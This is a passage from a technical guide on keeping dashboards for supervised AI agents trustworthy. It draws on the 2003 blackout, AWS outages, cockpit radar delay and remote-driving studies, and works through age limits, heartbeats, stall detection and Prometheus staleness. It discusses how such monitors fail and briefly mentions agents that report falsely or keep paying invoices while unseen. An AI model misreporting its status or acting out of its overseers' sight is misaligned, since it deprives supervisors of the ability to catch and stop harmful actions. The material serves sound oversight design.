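At 14:27 a line that FirstEnergy shared with AEP, a neighbouring utility, disconnected and reconnected. AEP phoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm from their end of the line. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51 but did not follow it up. AEP phoned again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. AEP's staff, whose information was correct, then decided to treat the event as a "fluke".

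At about 15:35, two power plants and another FirstEnergy control centre also called to report voltage spikes or fault recorders that had switched on. The operators now thought something was wrong, but on somebody else's network, and at 15:41 one said, "I'm not showing anything."

The operators treated the absence of an alarm as evidence against the callers, which would have been sound if the alarm program had been working. Operators can settle such disagreements by checking which steps in the data path the two sources share. AEP's report came from a breaker at its own end of the line and did not pass through FirstEnergy's alarm program, so a failure of that program could not have produced it. The operators could also have opened the display of the breakers at their own end, because the control system was still collecting valid readings. According to the Task Force, they compared AEP's information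 with the actual breaker positions only after AEP told them, at 15:45, that the line was out for good.

Outside reports can be wrong too. Also at 15:45, a tree-trimming crew reported a real fault to the control room but named the wrong line, a nearby one on which the operators could see power flowing. The operators were right to doubt the report. As on the Royal Majesty, the useful check is a source that doesn't pass through the suspect step, regardless of who seems more likely to be right.

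### The regional coordinator's missing picture

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated the grid across the region, should have given FirstEnergy's operators a second check on their system. MISO's tools also failed that afternoon, for separate reasons.

The main one was a state estimator, a program that fits measurements from part of the network to a mathematical model of the whole. This gives consistent voltages and power flows even where there are no sensors. A second program then simulates the loss of each important line or power plant and warns if the remaining equipment would overload. Both programs depend on the model correctly showing which lines are in service.

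At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error, because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and got good results by 13:07. He then forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40 and switched the trigger back on, but the estimator failed again. Another line, in southern Ohio, had disconnected at 14:02, and no automatic link carried its status to the model. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line might be the problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work with the wrong status. MISO then phoned the neighbouring coordinator, which confirmed that the line was out, and by 15:41 both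 programs had produced good results. The third of FirstEnergy's lines disconnected in the same minute.

The estimator correctly reported a large error or no result when its model did not match the measurements. The old value came from the model's list of lines and then from the operator's answer, so the table should include people as well as software.

MISO also had a simpler tool that monitored selected groups of lines. It got its outage information from a shared industry database not designed for live use. Some companies updated the database immediately after an event, and others only once a day. After the first FirstEnergy line failed at 15:05, the tool still treated it as available. NERC calculated that with up-to-date information the tool would have shown a dangerous overload risk as early as 15:10, 22 minutes before the second line failed.

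MISO did receive data about the first line's outage. Its screens showed that certain breakers had changed position, but its software could not yet infer from this that the line was out, and staff realised what had happened only when they reviewed the log that evening. A step in the data path can therefore pass on a correct, current value and still lose the information the operator needs.

The failures at MISO and FirstEnergy reinforced each other. MISO lacked the analysis that might have convinced FirstEnergy's operators there was a problem, and those operators had no alarms that might have prompted them to ask MISO. Better information might not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force estimated that FirstEnergy would have had to cut 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57, and its operators had little training for such an emergency.

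### A dashboard that depends on what it monitors

At FirstEnergy, the alarm program failed before the first of the three lines was lost, and for an unrelated reason. It is worse when the failure of the supervised system also disables the dashboard. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, had this problem with its public status page.

On 28 February 2017, at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an AWS employee working on a billing problem in S3, the company's file-storage service, tried to remove a few servers. The employee entered part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. AWS had to restart two essential S3 subsystems, and S3 could not serve requests from its Northern Virginia region while they restarted.

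According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, staff could not update the status of individual services on the page until 11:37, because the console for doing so depended on S3. For two hours they posted news on Twitter and in a banner at the top of the page. The summary does not describe how the individual entries looked during that time, but they presumably kept their last settings if staff could not change them. In the table's terms, the console held the last value, and it failed when that value became wrong.

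eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash* reported that the page became accurate once S3 was running again. Amazon's times suggest a slightly different order, since staff regained the ability to update entries 49 minutes before S3 began to serve requests at 12:26. Amazon does not explain how they managed it. It later changed the console to run across several regions.

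A dependency shared by a system and its dashboard can make them much more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose the system is down 1 per cent of the time, and the dashboard is unable to show the system's state 1 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, they are down together 0.01 per cent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If outages of the same database cause half of each one's downtime, they are down together at least 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 44 hours a year. Measured separately, each is as reliable as before, but the chance that the dashboard is down when the system fails has risen from one in a hundred to about one in two.

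Such dependencies can pass through several services, which makes them hard to find. In November 2020 a failure of Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service, impaired Cognito, the sign-in service that the tool for updating the status page relied on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) reports that a backup tool with few dependencies worked as intended, but that staff were slow to post with it because they seldom used it.

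The same failure cut off most of the data going to CloudWatch, the monitoring service that Amazon's customers use. CloudWatch's alarms changed to a state called "insufficient data". This was much better than the silence of FirstEnergy's alarms because it distinguished "no problem" from "no information". Some of the delayed data arrived hours later and filled in the charts. Operators may not have had that data during the incident, so anyone reading the charts afterward should check when it arrived.

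A system can also depend on the tool that monitors it. Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs, had to send data to CloudWatch each time it ran one. When CloudWatch stopped accepting the data, Lambda's servers stored it locally until they ran short of memory, and customers' programs began to fail. An agent that waits for the dashboard to accept its status report has the same weakness.

In December 2021, congestion on an internal network cut off the live monitoring that Amazon's engineers were using to look for the cause, so they had to work from logs. According to AWS (2021), the congestion also hindered the status page from switching to its standby region, although staff were updating the page successfully by 8:22, 52 minutes after the trouble began. Because the switch depended on the congested network, the standby copy had not fully solved the problem of 2017. TechTarget pointed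 out that running a system in several places all the time avoids this switch, though keeping the copies synchronized is difficult.

Amazon's accounts are unusually frank, but they come from the company concerned and cover only incidents large enough to publish, so they can't show how common such dependencies are. Still, they show that even an operator as experienced as Amazon kept finding new ones after fixing the first. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* describes another from July 2024, when trouble in Kinesis again affected part of CloudWatch.

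### The path behind the twelve-agent dashboard

The status of each of the wholesale company's twelve agents might pass through six steps. The agent reports its state. An adapter, a small program running beside the agent, translates the report into the dashboard's common format. A queue holds the report until the store, a database, can save it. A query reads the store and prepares the page, and the supervisor's browser displays it.

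*Agent System Operations* (2026) found that most tools for monitoring AI agents collect measurements, logs and traces in the same way as other monitoring software, so these steps should be familiar to any software engineer. The first row below is based on Gosmar and colleagues, who note that a crashed or hung agent looks just like a slow one. The other rows are inferred from how such parts usually work, and a designer would need to check them against the actual product.

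| Step | Likely failure | What the next step receives | Holds an old value without a sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Crashes, or hangs while waiting for a tool | Nothing, as during a long task | No, but its silence is ambiguous |
| Adapter | Loses contact with the agent but keeps running | The last status, sent again with a new time | **Yes** |
| Queue | Fills faster than the store can empty it | Genuine reports, minutes late | **Yes** |
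| Store | Stops accepting new records but still answers requests | The last saved row | **Yes** |
| Query | Returns a saved copy of an earlier result, or counts missing records as zero | The last result, or a default | **Yes** |
| Browser | Loses its connection to the server | The supervisor sees the last page | **Yes** |

Five of the six steps, all but the agent, can hold an old value without any sign that it is old. When the agent stops reporting, the later steps fill the gap with the last status they received. If agent 3 crashes, the adapter, the store, the query and the browser may each still hold a copy of "working". Clearing one copy is not enough, because the next refresh can restore the old value from another.

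The adapter is the most dangerous step because no later step can recover the data's true age if the adapter puts a new time on an old status. The adapter should pass on the agent's observation time unchanged and report any loss of contact separately. It should also have an "unknown" status. An adapter that translates unrecognised words as "idle" is supplying a default, as MISO's tool did when it assumed a line was in service.

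A queue can make old data look live even when every part is working. Suppose 12 agents each report every five seconds, which makes 144 reports a minute, and the store can save only 120 a minute. After half an hour, the agents have sent 4,320 reports and the store has saved 3,600. The page then shows the agents as they were five minutes earlier, although its rows still change twice a second.

Alerts need their own row because the program that emails the supervisor when an agent fails probably reads from the queue or the store separately from the page, as FirstEnergy's alarm program ran separately from its screens. It can stall while the table of agents stays current, and the supervisor will see an empty inbox and assume that all is well. The page can also stall while alerts keep arriving, so an alert that contradicts the page is worth checking at the agent itself.

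Engineers can test part of the table directly. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that wraps around an existing group of agents, records what passes between agents, tools and AI models, and introduces faults at the same points. Its developers have tried it on a small demonstration and one real system. The tool covers only the agents' end of the path, so the designer still has to check the queue, the store and the browser separately.

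The last task is to look for dependencies that the agents and the dashboard share. The designer lists everything the agents need to work and everything the dashboard needs to show their state, then compares the lists. Likely overlaps are the cloud region, the database, the network and the sign-in service. The AI model provider is another if the dashboard also uses it to summarize the agents' work. The company may accept some of these overlaps, because a fully separate dashboard costs more and needs its own maintenance. But the control that cuts off an agent's access to the payment system should not share these dependencies. If it uses the same sign-in service as the agents, an outage there could lock the supervisor out while agent 5, already signed in, keeps making payments.

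## Set how old is too old

Tracing the data path shows where an old value can reach the screen. To judge whether that value is too old, a designer also needs an age limit in seconds or minutes, based on the decision the value is used for.

### Start from the decision

Suppose agent 5 pays an invoice that it should have rejected, and the bank holds each payment for 120 seconds before releasing the money. The supervisor can cancel the payment during the hold but not afterwards. The payment therefore has to appear on her screen, she has to notice that it is wrong, and her cancellation has to take effect, all within 120 seconds:

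age limit + time to notice + time to act ≤ time until harm can no longer be undone

If she needs 20 seconds to notice and 30 seconds to act, the age limit is 120 − 20 − 30 = 70 seconds.

The formula uses the age of the data in place of the time an event takes to appear on screen, because both have the same maximum. An event that happens just after an observation stays hidden until the next observation reaches the screen, and the displayed value is oldest just before that observation replaces it.

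Estimates of how long the supervisor takes to notice and to act should be based on her slower responses, since a plan based on her typical time will fail whenever she is slower than usual. The time to act also includes the time the system takes to respond to her command. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a report on tests of a remotely driven vehicle, found that the network and the steering mechanism could together delay a steering command by up to 750 milliseconds. The researchers therefore considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. In 750 milliseconds, a vehicle travels about four metres at 20 km/h and more than ten metres at 50 km/h.

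Driving slowly leaves more time before harm occurs, and a company can often arrange a similar delay for its agents' actions. If the bank agreed to hold payments for five minutes, the age limit would rise from 70 to 250 seconds without any change to the dashboard.

The time to notice is the easiest figure to underestimate. Twenty seconds is plausible if an alert points to the payment. A supervisor who gets no alert and reads all twelve rows every ten minutes could take 600 seconds to notice it, and even current data would then be too late. If the subtraction gives zero or less, the display can't support the decision, so the company has to require approval before the agent acts or have software stop the agent automatically.

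### Add up the waiting times

Even when every part of a dashboard works, its data is somewhat old. Suppose agent 5 reports its state every 10 seconds, the monitoring software exports the latest report every 15 seconds, and the supervisor's page refreshes every 30 seconds. Moving the data from the agent to the software and then to the page takes two seconds in total, and nobody has synchronised the three timers.

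In the worst case, the export runs just before a new report arrives, so it picks up one that is already 10 seconds old. The page then refreshes just before the next export, which adds 15 seconds, and keeps the value on screen for another 30:

worst-case age = sum of all periods + sum of delays = 10 + 15 + 30 + 2 = 57 seconds

On average, a value waits for half of each period:

average age = sum of half the periods + sum of delays = 5 + 7.5 + 15 + 2 = 29.5 seconds

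Ji, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) similarly add up the delays in the control loop for remote driving, because the delays occur one after another. They also note that the total can change over time, so a designer should measure it more than once.

The limit should apply to the worst-case age, because the data is older than the average about half the time. At 57 seconds, the page meets the 70-second limit. But if agent 5 acts every four seconds, the screen can be 14 actions behind. By the time the supervisor notices a problem and stops the agent, 107 seconds may have passed, enough for 26 actions.

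The margin of 13 seconds is also small. One lost report raises the worst case to 67 seconds, which is still acceptable, but one failed export raises it to 72 and one failed refresh to 87. The easiest improvement is usually to shorten the longest period. Refreshing the page every five seconds would cut the worst case from 57 to 32 seconds, whereas having the agent report twice as often would cut it by only five seconds.

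Both formulas assume that each step passes on the latest value. If a queue has fallen behind, the delay from its backlog has to be added. The average also assumes that the timers drift relative to one another, which may not happen. Here, 10 and 15 both divide evenly into 30, so accurate timers will stay in the same alignment until one of them restarts. That alignment determines the greatest age the page reaches, which can be anywhere from 32 to 57 seconds. An engineer might measure a maximum of 35 seconds one afternoon and 55 after a restart, so it is worth calculating the worst case as well as measuring it.

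### Radar weather in the cockpit

The calculation is useless if the age on the screen is counted from the wrong moment. Pilots of light aircraft in the United States have had this problem with images from NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars. A weather service combines scans from many sites into one image, called a mosaic, and sends it to a cockpit display.

*Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* (Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues, 2022) lists the stages that each add delay: the radar's sweep, transmission, assembly of the image, distribution, the link to the aircraft and drawing on the display. A radar needs five or six minutes to scan from its lowest angle to its highest, and most systems wait for the full scan before processing any of it. Hughes (2018), writing for the FAA, says the mosaic takes 5 to 15 minutes to build and up to five more to reach the cockpit.

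The pilot needed to know how old the radar observations were, but the display counted age from when the weather service assembled the mosaic. In a safety alert, the NTSB (2012) warned that in extreme cases the oldest radar data could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that a service may update the mosaic every five minutes or so without having new data from every site.

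The alert cited two fatal accidents. In one, a helicopter crashed in Tennessee after its pilot received an image marked as one minute old but showing conditions about five minutes old. In the other, a Piper aircraft broke up in Texas after flying into a developing rain shower, killing the pilot and four passengers. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, the last three images the pilot received should each have shown an age of one minute, but the conditions in them were six, seven and almost eight minutes old.

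A storm moving at 30 knots covers four nautical miles in eight minutes, and it can grow in that time. A pilot who rejected any image more than five minutes old would have accepted all three, because their displayed ages were well within that limit. The accidents don't prove that the age labels caused them, since investigators can establish which images reached a cockpit more easily than how the pilot used them.

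A line on an agent dashboard such as "All orders on schedule, updated 5 seconds ago" may combine reports from four agents, one of which last reported ten minutes ago. The dashboard should date a combined value by its oldest input, because that input alone could make the statement false.

### Pilots who knew about the delay

Correct labels and training may not be enough. A writer for Aviation Week thought it unlikely that any current pilot was unaware of the delay in NEXRAD data, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database in which NEXRAD featured in the analysis. Eight of them involved loss of control in flight.

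*Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display* (Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues, 2001) tested how pilots use delayed weather images. In the study, 24 instrument-rated pilots flew a simulator with almost no visibility, and half of them had a cockpit weather display. The researchers told that half twice that the radar image could be 7 to 14 minutes old and that they should compare its timestamp with the clock.

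Many of the pilots said they knew about the delay at first but soon treated the image as current. Two said a delay of 7 to 14 minutes was real time to them, compared with a pre-flight chart that could be hours old. Most did not consistently work out the image's age, and the researchers found that doing so at every glance would have been too much work. Half of those with the display misjudged their distance from dangerous weather by a factor of two to four. Every pilot who got the distance wrong thought the storm was farther away than it was.

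The pilots had to make two main decisions, one about approaching Richmond airport and one about avoiding storms on the way to Wallops Island. Of those without the display, five of 12 made good decisions both times. Of those with it, only two of 13 did. (The report gives the size of this group as 12 in some places and 13 in others.)

Delay was probably not the main reason for the difference. The display did not show the aircraft's own position, which many pilots struggled to work out. The researchers designed the Richmond decision to bring out the danger of old data, but the display made no statistically significant difference there. It made decisions significantly worse only on the way to Wallops, where the main difficulty was judging position. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people stop allowing for a known delay than that delay alone leads to bad decisions.

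Dumont and colleagues isolated the effect of delay more cleanly. Thirty participants judged their distance from storms in 27 scenarios, using images that were current, 7 minutes old or 11 minutes old. Their estimates varied more with older images, but the delay had no consistent effect on how quickly they answered or how confident they were. The researchers called some of the results disappointing, and participants worked remotely because of the pandemic. Even so, if people don't become less confident as data gets older, their confidence is a poor guide to whether the data is still good enough.

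The same team is trying to correct for the delay by calculating where each storm has moved since the radar saw it. Their forecasts were off by about 1.5 kilometres over 15 minutes. This works because storms tend to keep moving in the same direction. But an agent's status changes abruptly, and nobody can calculate from a two-minute-old status of "working" whether the agent has since crashed. A dashboard for agents usually has to get newer data or show that it has none.

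### What remote drivers notice

More recent measurements come from remote driving, where the delays are much shorter. A person in a control room steers a vehicle using its video, which arrives a fraction of a second late. In *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) analysed three simulator experiments with 114 participants and a fourth experiment in which 18 people drove a real vehicle remotely.

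In the simulators, the total delay ranged from 74 to 289 milliseconds. The researchers did not tell 88 of the participants that it would change between laps, and only three of the 88 said they thought it had. Others blamed stiff brakes, oversensitive steering or their own tiredness, or believed they had improved with practice. The 88 still adapted their driving as much as those who knew about the delay. The researchers judged delays of up to 289 milliseconds manageable after a short learning period. With the real vehicle, most participants noticed that something had changed at the longest delay, 495 milliseconds, but one noticed no difference.

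This gives some experimental support to the earlier judgement that a supervisor is unlikely to notice data that arrives late but keeps updating. The support is indirect, because these delays were far shorter than those on an agent dashboard, and because the drivers could feel the vehicle respond late to the steering wheel, a clue that someone reading a status table doesn't have.

Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, asked 25 people to drive a simulated vehicle with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and two levels of video quality. Longer delay and poorer video each increased the drivers' workload and made their performance modestly worse. At 300 milliseconds, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case with the better video, but not with the poorer video. Stress and effort may therefore rise before performance visibly suffers.

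The researchers also measured the equipment's delay before they added any. It was about 413 milliseconds, so their "100" and "300" millisecond conditions were really about 500 and 700. A designer who adds up only the delays listed in a specification can underestimate the total in the same way. A better check is to change something at the source and time how long it takes to appear on the screen.

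Jernberg and Andersson found no agreed limit on delay in earlier research on remote driving. Some studies found harm above 170 milliseconds, others accepted 500 for simple tasks at low speed, and continuous driving seemed impossible above 700. Since the figures for this one task span a fourfold range, a designer can't simply copy a limit from another industry. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reviews earlier work that found steady delays easier to cope with than variable ones. A page that is always 40 seconds behind may therefore be easier to use than one whose delay varies between 5 and 57 seconds, although the studies concerned driving, not supervision.

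### Clocks that disagree

The two times needed to calculate data age often come from different machines. The agent's computer timestamps the observation, and the dashboard's server supplies the current time. Any difference between their clocks makes the calculated age wrong by the same amount.

If the agent's clock is 40 seconds ahead of the server's, a report that is 100 seconds old will appear to be 60 seconds old, and the dashboard will accept it under the 70-second limit. If the agent's clock is 40 seconds behind, a report that is 35 seconds old will appear to be 75 seconds old and cause a false alarm. A clock that runs ahead is more dangerous because somebody will probably investigate a false alarm, while old data that looks new triggers no alarm.

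Small clock errors build up. A clock that gains 50 microseconds every second is 4.3 seconds ahead after a day and more than 70 seconds after 17 days. Larger errors can appear suddenly if a program records local time without its time zone, or if a virtual machine resumes after a pause with its clock still set to the time when it paused.

Computers can correct most of this by comparing clocks over the network. Suppose the server asks the agent's machine for the time at 14:00:00.0 and receives the answer "14:00:40.1" at 14:00:00.2. The round trip took 0.2 seconds, so the agent's machine probably answered at about 14:00:00.1 by the server's clock, which means its clock is 40 seconds ahead. The request and the answer may have taken different amounts of time to arrive, but the estimate can be wrong by at most half the round trip, or 0.1 seconds. The Network Time Protocol, the usual method for synchronising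 computers, uses the same idea and repeats the comparison regularly.

Some clock error always remains, and the dashboard should subtract it from the limit. If the clocks agree to within two seconds, a 70-second limit on a report's calculated age should become 68 seconds. The server should also check for negative ages, which make a report appear to come from the future. They are a clear sign of a clock error, and software hides that error if it rounds them up to zero and displays "just now".

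Another method avoids comparing clocks. Each machine uses an internal timer, which clock corrections do not affect, to measure how long it holds a report, and adds that time to the report's age before passing it on. For example, if the agent sends a report with an age of 3 seconds and the adapter holds it for 4 more, the adapter passes it on with an age of 7 seconds. These timers cannot measure time spent on the network, so the designer has to add an upper limit for it. If any step fails to add its holding time, the data will look newer than it is.

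### A limit for each decision

The decisions that a supervisor makes from one page can differ greatly in urgency. The table applies the formula to four of them, with invented but plausible times:

| Decision | Time until harm can no longer be undone | Time to notice | Time to act | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a wrong payment by agent 5 | 120 s | 20 s | 30 s | 70 s |
| Stop agent 7 after at most ten wrong messages, sent one every 4 s | 40 s | 20 s | 30 s | None is short enough |
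| Change agent 9's delivery plan before the van leaves | 30 min | 5 min | 10 min | 15 min |
| Give agent 3 more work this afternoon | 3 h | 30 min | 30 min | 2 h |

A single limit for the whole page would serve these decisions badly. If agent 9 reports its delivery plan every five minutes, which is frequent enough for its purpose, a 70-second limit would mark the plan as stale about three-quarters of the time. The supervisor would soon learn to ignore the mark, as the Royal Majesty's officers may have learned to ignore the letters on their GPS receiver. A 15-minute limit would avoid these false warnings, but the page would show a 14-minute-old payment status as live, 12 minutes after the bank had released the money.

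von Kelsch, Kane and Muller (2017), in *Techniques for Managing Stale Mission Information through Card-Based Interfaces*, designed a mission-planning screen along these lines. It gives information expiry dates and can mark individual fields as stale, not just a whole card. The team's evaluations were preliminary and informal, so they do not show how much this reduces errors.

Setting a limit for each field takes more work, but a dashboard with twelve agents may need only four or five different limits. If a field is used for several decisions, the shortest limit should apply unless the page can show which decisions the value is still recent enough for. No age limit will work for the decision about agent 7, which needs a different safeguard, such as holding its messages until the supervisor approves them.

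## Detect silence, frozen values and stalled work

An age limit protects the supervisor only if software enforces it, and that software must keep working when the component it watches fails. An agent that has crashed or lost its network connection cannot report the problem. FirstEnergy's alarm program, for example, could not raise an alarm about its own stall.

Silence is the only sign of such a failure, and it is informative only if the sender and receiver have an agreed schedule for messages. If agent 3 must report every 10 seconds whether or not anything has changed, a minute without a report shows that something has failed, but not what. If it reports only when its status changes, a minute without a report could mean either that something has failed or that its status hasn't changed.

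The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), the draft by Gosmar and colleagues that the twelve-agent dashboard comes from, turns this idea into detailed rules. Version 0.1, dated 16 October 2026, is still an unendorsed proposal without field results, but the design is detailed enough that designers can look for gaps in it before building something similar.

### A deadline for every heartbeat

Under ASP, agents send short messages to a status server, which holds the current state of every agent and passes changes to the dashboard. When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. It must then send at least one message per interval. Any message from the agent itself counts as a heartbeat, but messages about it from other components do not.

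If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals, the server marks the agent as "unreachable", a label that agents may not apply to themselves. The server should keep the agent's last known task and mark it as stale. An agent that shuts down on purpose signs off first, and the server lists it as "offline" so that a planned stop does not look like a failure.

In one of the draft's examples, an agent with a 10-second interval sends its last message at 17:01:39 and the server marks it unreachable at 17:02:04, 25 seconds later. That is comfortably inside the 70-second limit for cancelling a wrong payment. At the permitted maximum of 300 seconds, the warning comes after 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, which is more than ten times the limit. An agent can therefore follow the draft to the letter and still be useless for this decision. The designer has to work back from the limit:

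longest interval = (age limit − delay on the way to the screen) ÷ 2.5

With a delay of two seconds, the longest heartbeat interval for agent 5 is (70 − 2) ÷ 2.5, or about 27 seconds. This assumes that the server sends the warning to the page at once. If the warning may wait up to 15 seconds for an export and 30 seconds for a page refresh, as in the earlier calculation, then even with a 10-second heartbeat it can take 25 + 15 + 30 + 2 = 72 seconds, which is two seconds too late.

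The draft's deadline also runs from when the last message arrived, not when the agent sent it, so any dashboard with a queue can be late to show a crash. If the queue is five minutes behind when agent 3 crashes, the agent's old heartbeats keep arriving every 10 seconds for another five minutes, and the server does not mark it unreachable during that time. Every ASP message carries the time of the event, so the server can easily check each message's age as well, with an allowance for clock error.

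An agent marked "unreachable" may still be running. Agent 5 may have lost its connection to the status server but not to the bank, in which case it may be paying invoices without anyone being able to see it. For such cases, the draft has an optional probe in which the server sends one request to an address that the agent supplied when it registered. If the agent answers, the fault is probably in the reporting path. No answer could mean a crash or a wider network failure. The probe works only for agents that accept incoming connections, which many firewalls block.

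### Agents that run without advancing

As the example of agent 8 showed, a heartbeat proves only that the part of the program sending it is running. If an adapter sends the heartbeats for an agent, they may prove only that the adapter is running.

Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop, so that they stop if the loop gets stuck. But this can also make a working agent appear stuck. If the loop blocks for 40 seconds while waiting for an AI model to answer, an agent with a 10-second heartbeat interval misses its deadline even though it is working normally. The programmer can avoid this by letting the loop continue while the model call is pending, but then the heartbeat no longer shows that the call is progressing.

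A progress counter helps detect agents that still send heartbeats but have stopped making progress. In ASP, the agent raises the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message, and includes the number in each heartbeat. The agent also declares how long it may go without completing a step. If it exceeds that limit while a task is in progress, the server marks it as "stalled". Tasks waiting by design, such as for a person's approval or another agent's answer, do not trigger the mark.

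Suppose agent 5 normally finishes a step within 20 seconds and has never needed more than 40. A stall limit of 45 seconds would give few false alarms. The next heartbeat reports each completed step to the server up to 10 seconds later, so the warning comes at most 55 seconds after the last step, plus the delay in reaching the screen. An agent that renders images could need many minutes for a single step, so the draft advises setting the limit for each agent and, where useful, for each type of task.

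The counter measures all activity, useful or not. An agent that keeps calling a tool with the same wrong request completes a step each time, so its counter climbs steadily. A maximum duration for the whole task, another option in the draft, would catch some of these loops. For the wholesale company, a better counter might rise only when agent 5 finishes an invoice, because repeated failed calls would leave it unchanged.

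Other components often notice trouble before the agent reports it. If agent 1 calls agent 8 three times and gets no answer, it can report the timeouts to the server. ASP requires the server to record the report and expose it beside agent 8's own claim to be healthy, and the dashboard should highlight the disagreement. If a program that supervises the agent's process reports a crash, that report overrides the agent's last status until the agent sends something new. Outside reports like these also partly protect against agents that report falsely. But progress counters, probes and outside observations are all optional in version 0.1, so a product that advertises support for the protocol may offer only the heartbeat deadline.

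### Fast warnings and false alarms

A short deadline detects failures quickly but also causes false alarms when heartbeats are late or lost. The multiplier of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and a little delay. If two in a row are lost, the server raises a false alarm after 2.5 intervals, before the third heartbeat is due.

Twelve agents with a 10-second interval send 103,680 heartbeats a day. If the network loses one in a hundred, and losses are independent, two in a row go missing about 103,680 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 10 times a day. The supervisor would soon stop taking the resulting "unreachable" warnings seriously. Extending the deadline to 3.5 intervals would cut false alarms to about one every ten days and delay real warnings by only 10 seconds, which the 70-second limit allows. Real losses come in bunches, so the improvement would be smaller. The multiplier is best chosen after measuring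 the loss rate.

Some products wait far longer. Hazelcast is a system that spreads data over many servers, and a sample configuration in the *Failure Detector Configuration* section of its manual has a heartbeat every five seconds and a deadline of 120 seconds, or 24 intervals. With that setting, brief network trouble will rarely cause a false alarm, but the warning would come too late for agent 5's payments.

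A fixed deadline ignores how regular an agent's heartbeats usually are. An accrual failure detector takes this into account by calculating a level of suspicion that rises during a silence. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, which documents a widely used form of the method for software that runs on several machines, gives the formula:

φ = −log₁₀(1 − F(t))

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and F(t) is the probability that a heartbeat would have arrived by then. The software estimates F from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of past intervals. So 1 − F(t) is the chance that a working agent would be silent for this long. φ is 1 when that chance is one in ten, and 3 when it is one in a thousand.

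The table shows when the detector would warn about two agents that each send a heartbeat every 10 seconds on average. The intervals between heartbeats have a standard deviation of one second for the steady agent and three seconds for the irregular one.

| Threshold for φ | Chance of a silence this long | Warning for the steady agent | Warning for the irregular agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 13.1 s | 19.3 s |
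| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 15.6 s | 26.8 s |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 17.0 s | 31.1 s |

Pekko's default threshold is 8, and its documentation suggests raising it to 12 in cloud environments with network problems. The University of Illinois lecture slide *Suspicion Mechanisms in Cassandra* reports that in Cassandra, a distributed database, a threshold of 5 gives detection in 10 to 15 seconds in practice.

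These probabilities understate the risk of false alarms because the normal distribution accounts for heartbeats that arrive slightly early or late, but not for lost ones. Under that distribution, a threshold of 8 would give the twelve agents one false alarm in about two and a half years. But if the steady agent loses a single heartbeat, the detector raises a false alarm at 15.6 seconds, before the next heartbeat arrives at about 20 seconds.

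Pekko deals with this by adding a margin for acceptable pauses. A margin of 10 seconds would move the steady agent's warning to 25.6 seconds, almost the same as under ASP's simple rule. The fixed rule is therefore probably good enough for agents on a reliable company network. The adaptive rule is more useful when connections differ greatly, for example if some agents run on a supplier's machines. It also allows two reactions to the same silence, such as marking the row at a low threshold and calling the supervisor at a higher one. The designer should still keep a fixed maximum for silence, because a detector that learns from past intervals will gradually allow longer gaps as an agent's heartbeats slow down.

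### What Prometheus returns when data stops

Many companies will build the dashboard on monitoring software they already have, which has its own rules for missing data. Prometheus, a common open-source system for collecting measurements, fetches the current values from each program at regular intervals. Each fetch is called a scrape, and the sequence of values for one measurement is called a time series.

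According to Prometheus's *Querying basics*, Prometheus marks a series as stale when a scrape no longer returns a value that was there before, or soon after an operator removes the program from the monitoring list. Queries then return nothing for that series. "Stale" here means that the series has ended, which is narrower than the meaning used for the dashboard. A value can be far older than the age limit for a decision without Prometheus marking it as stale.

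Without a stale mark, a query returns the newest value from the past five minutes. Marks are missing in at least two situations. A Prometheus server that crashes or restarts cannot write them, as Robust Perception's *How should a monitoring system deal with metrics no longer being there?* explains. Prometheus also omits them by default for programs that attach their own timestamps to their measurements, so when such a program stops exporting a series, Prometheus goes on returning the last value for five minutes. A designer who supplies the true observation time, which is otherwise good practice, needs to change the setting that controls this.

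Teja (2022), a user of the software who discovered the five-minute rule by accident, reported in *Why don't I see gaps in instance vectors* that shutting the server down for less than five minutes left no gap in the graphs, while a longer shutdown did. Anyone who later looked at a graph without a gap would conclude that monitoring had never stopped.

Five minutes is more than four times the limit for agent 5's payments. An operator can shorten the period for the whole server or for a single query, but it has to stay well above the time between scrapes. Robust Perception advises scraping at least every two minutes or so, because at longer intervals a single failed scrape would leave the query with nothing to return. Five minutes is 2.5 times that interval, which matches ASP's multiplier and has the same purpose. At that ratio, a 60-second period would require a scrape at least every 24 seconds.

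Three other traps remain even with a shorter period:

- All values returned by a query for a single moment carry the timestamp of that moment. A page that calculates data age from it will show a four-minute-old value as new.
- An alert such as "more than five errors" cannot fire on a series that has disappeared. It needs a companion rule that fires when the series is missing, or the result is the same silence that misled FirstEnergy's operators.
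- If an adapter keeps exporting the last status of a dead agent, every scrape succeeds and the series never goes stale.

### What OpenTelemetry leaves open

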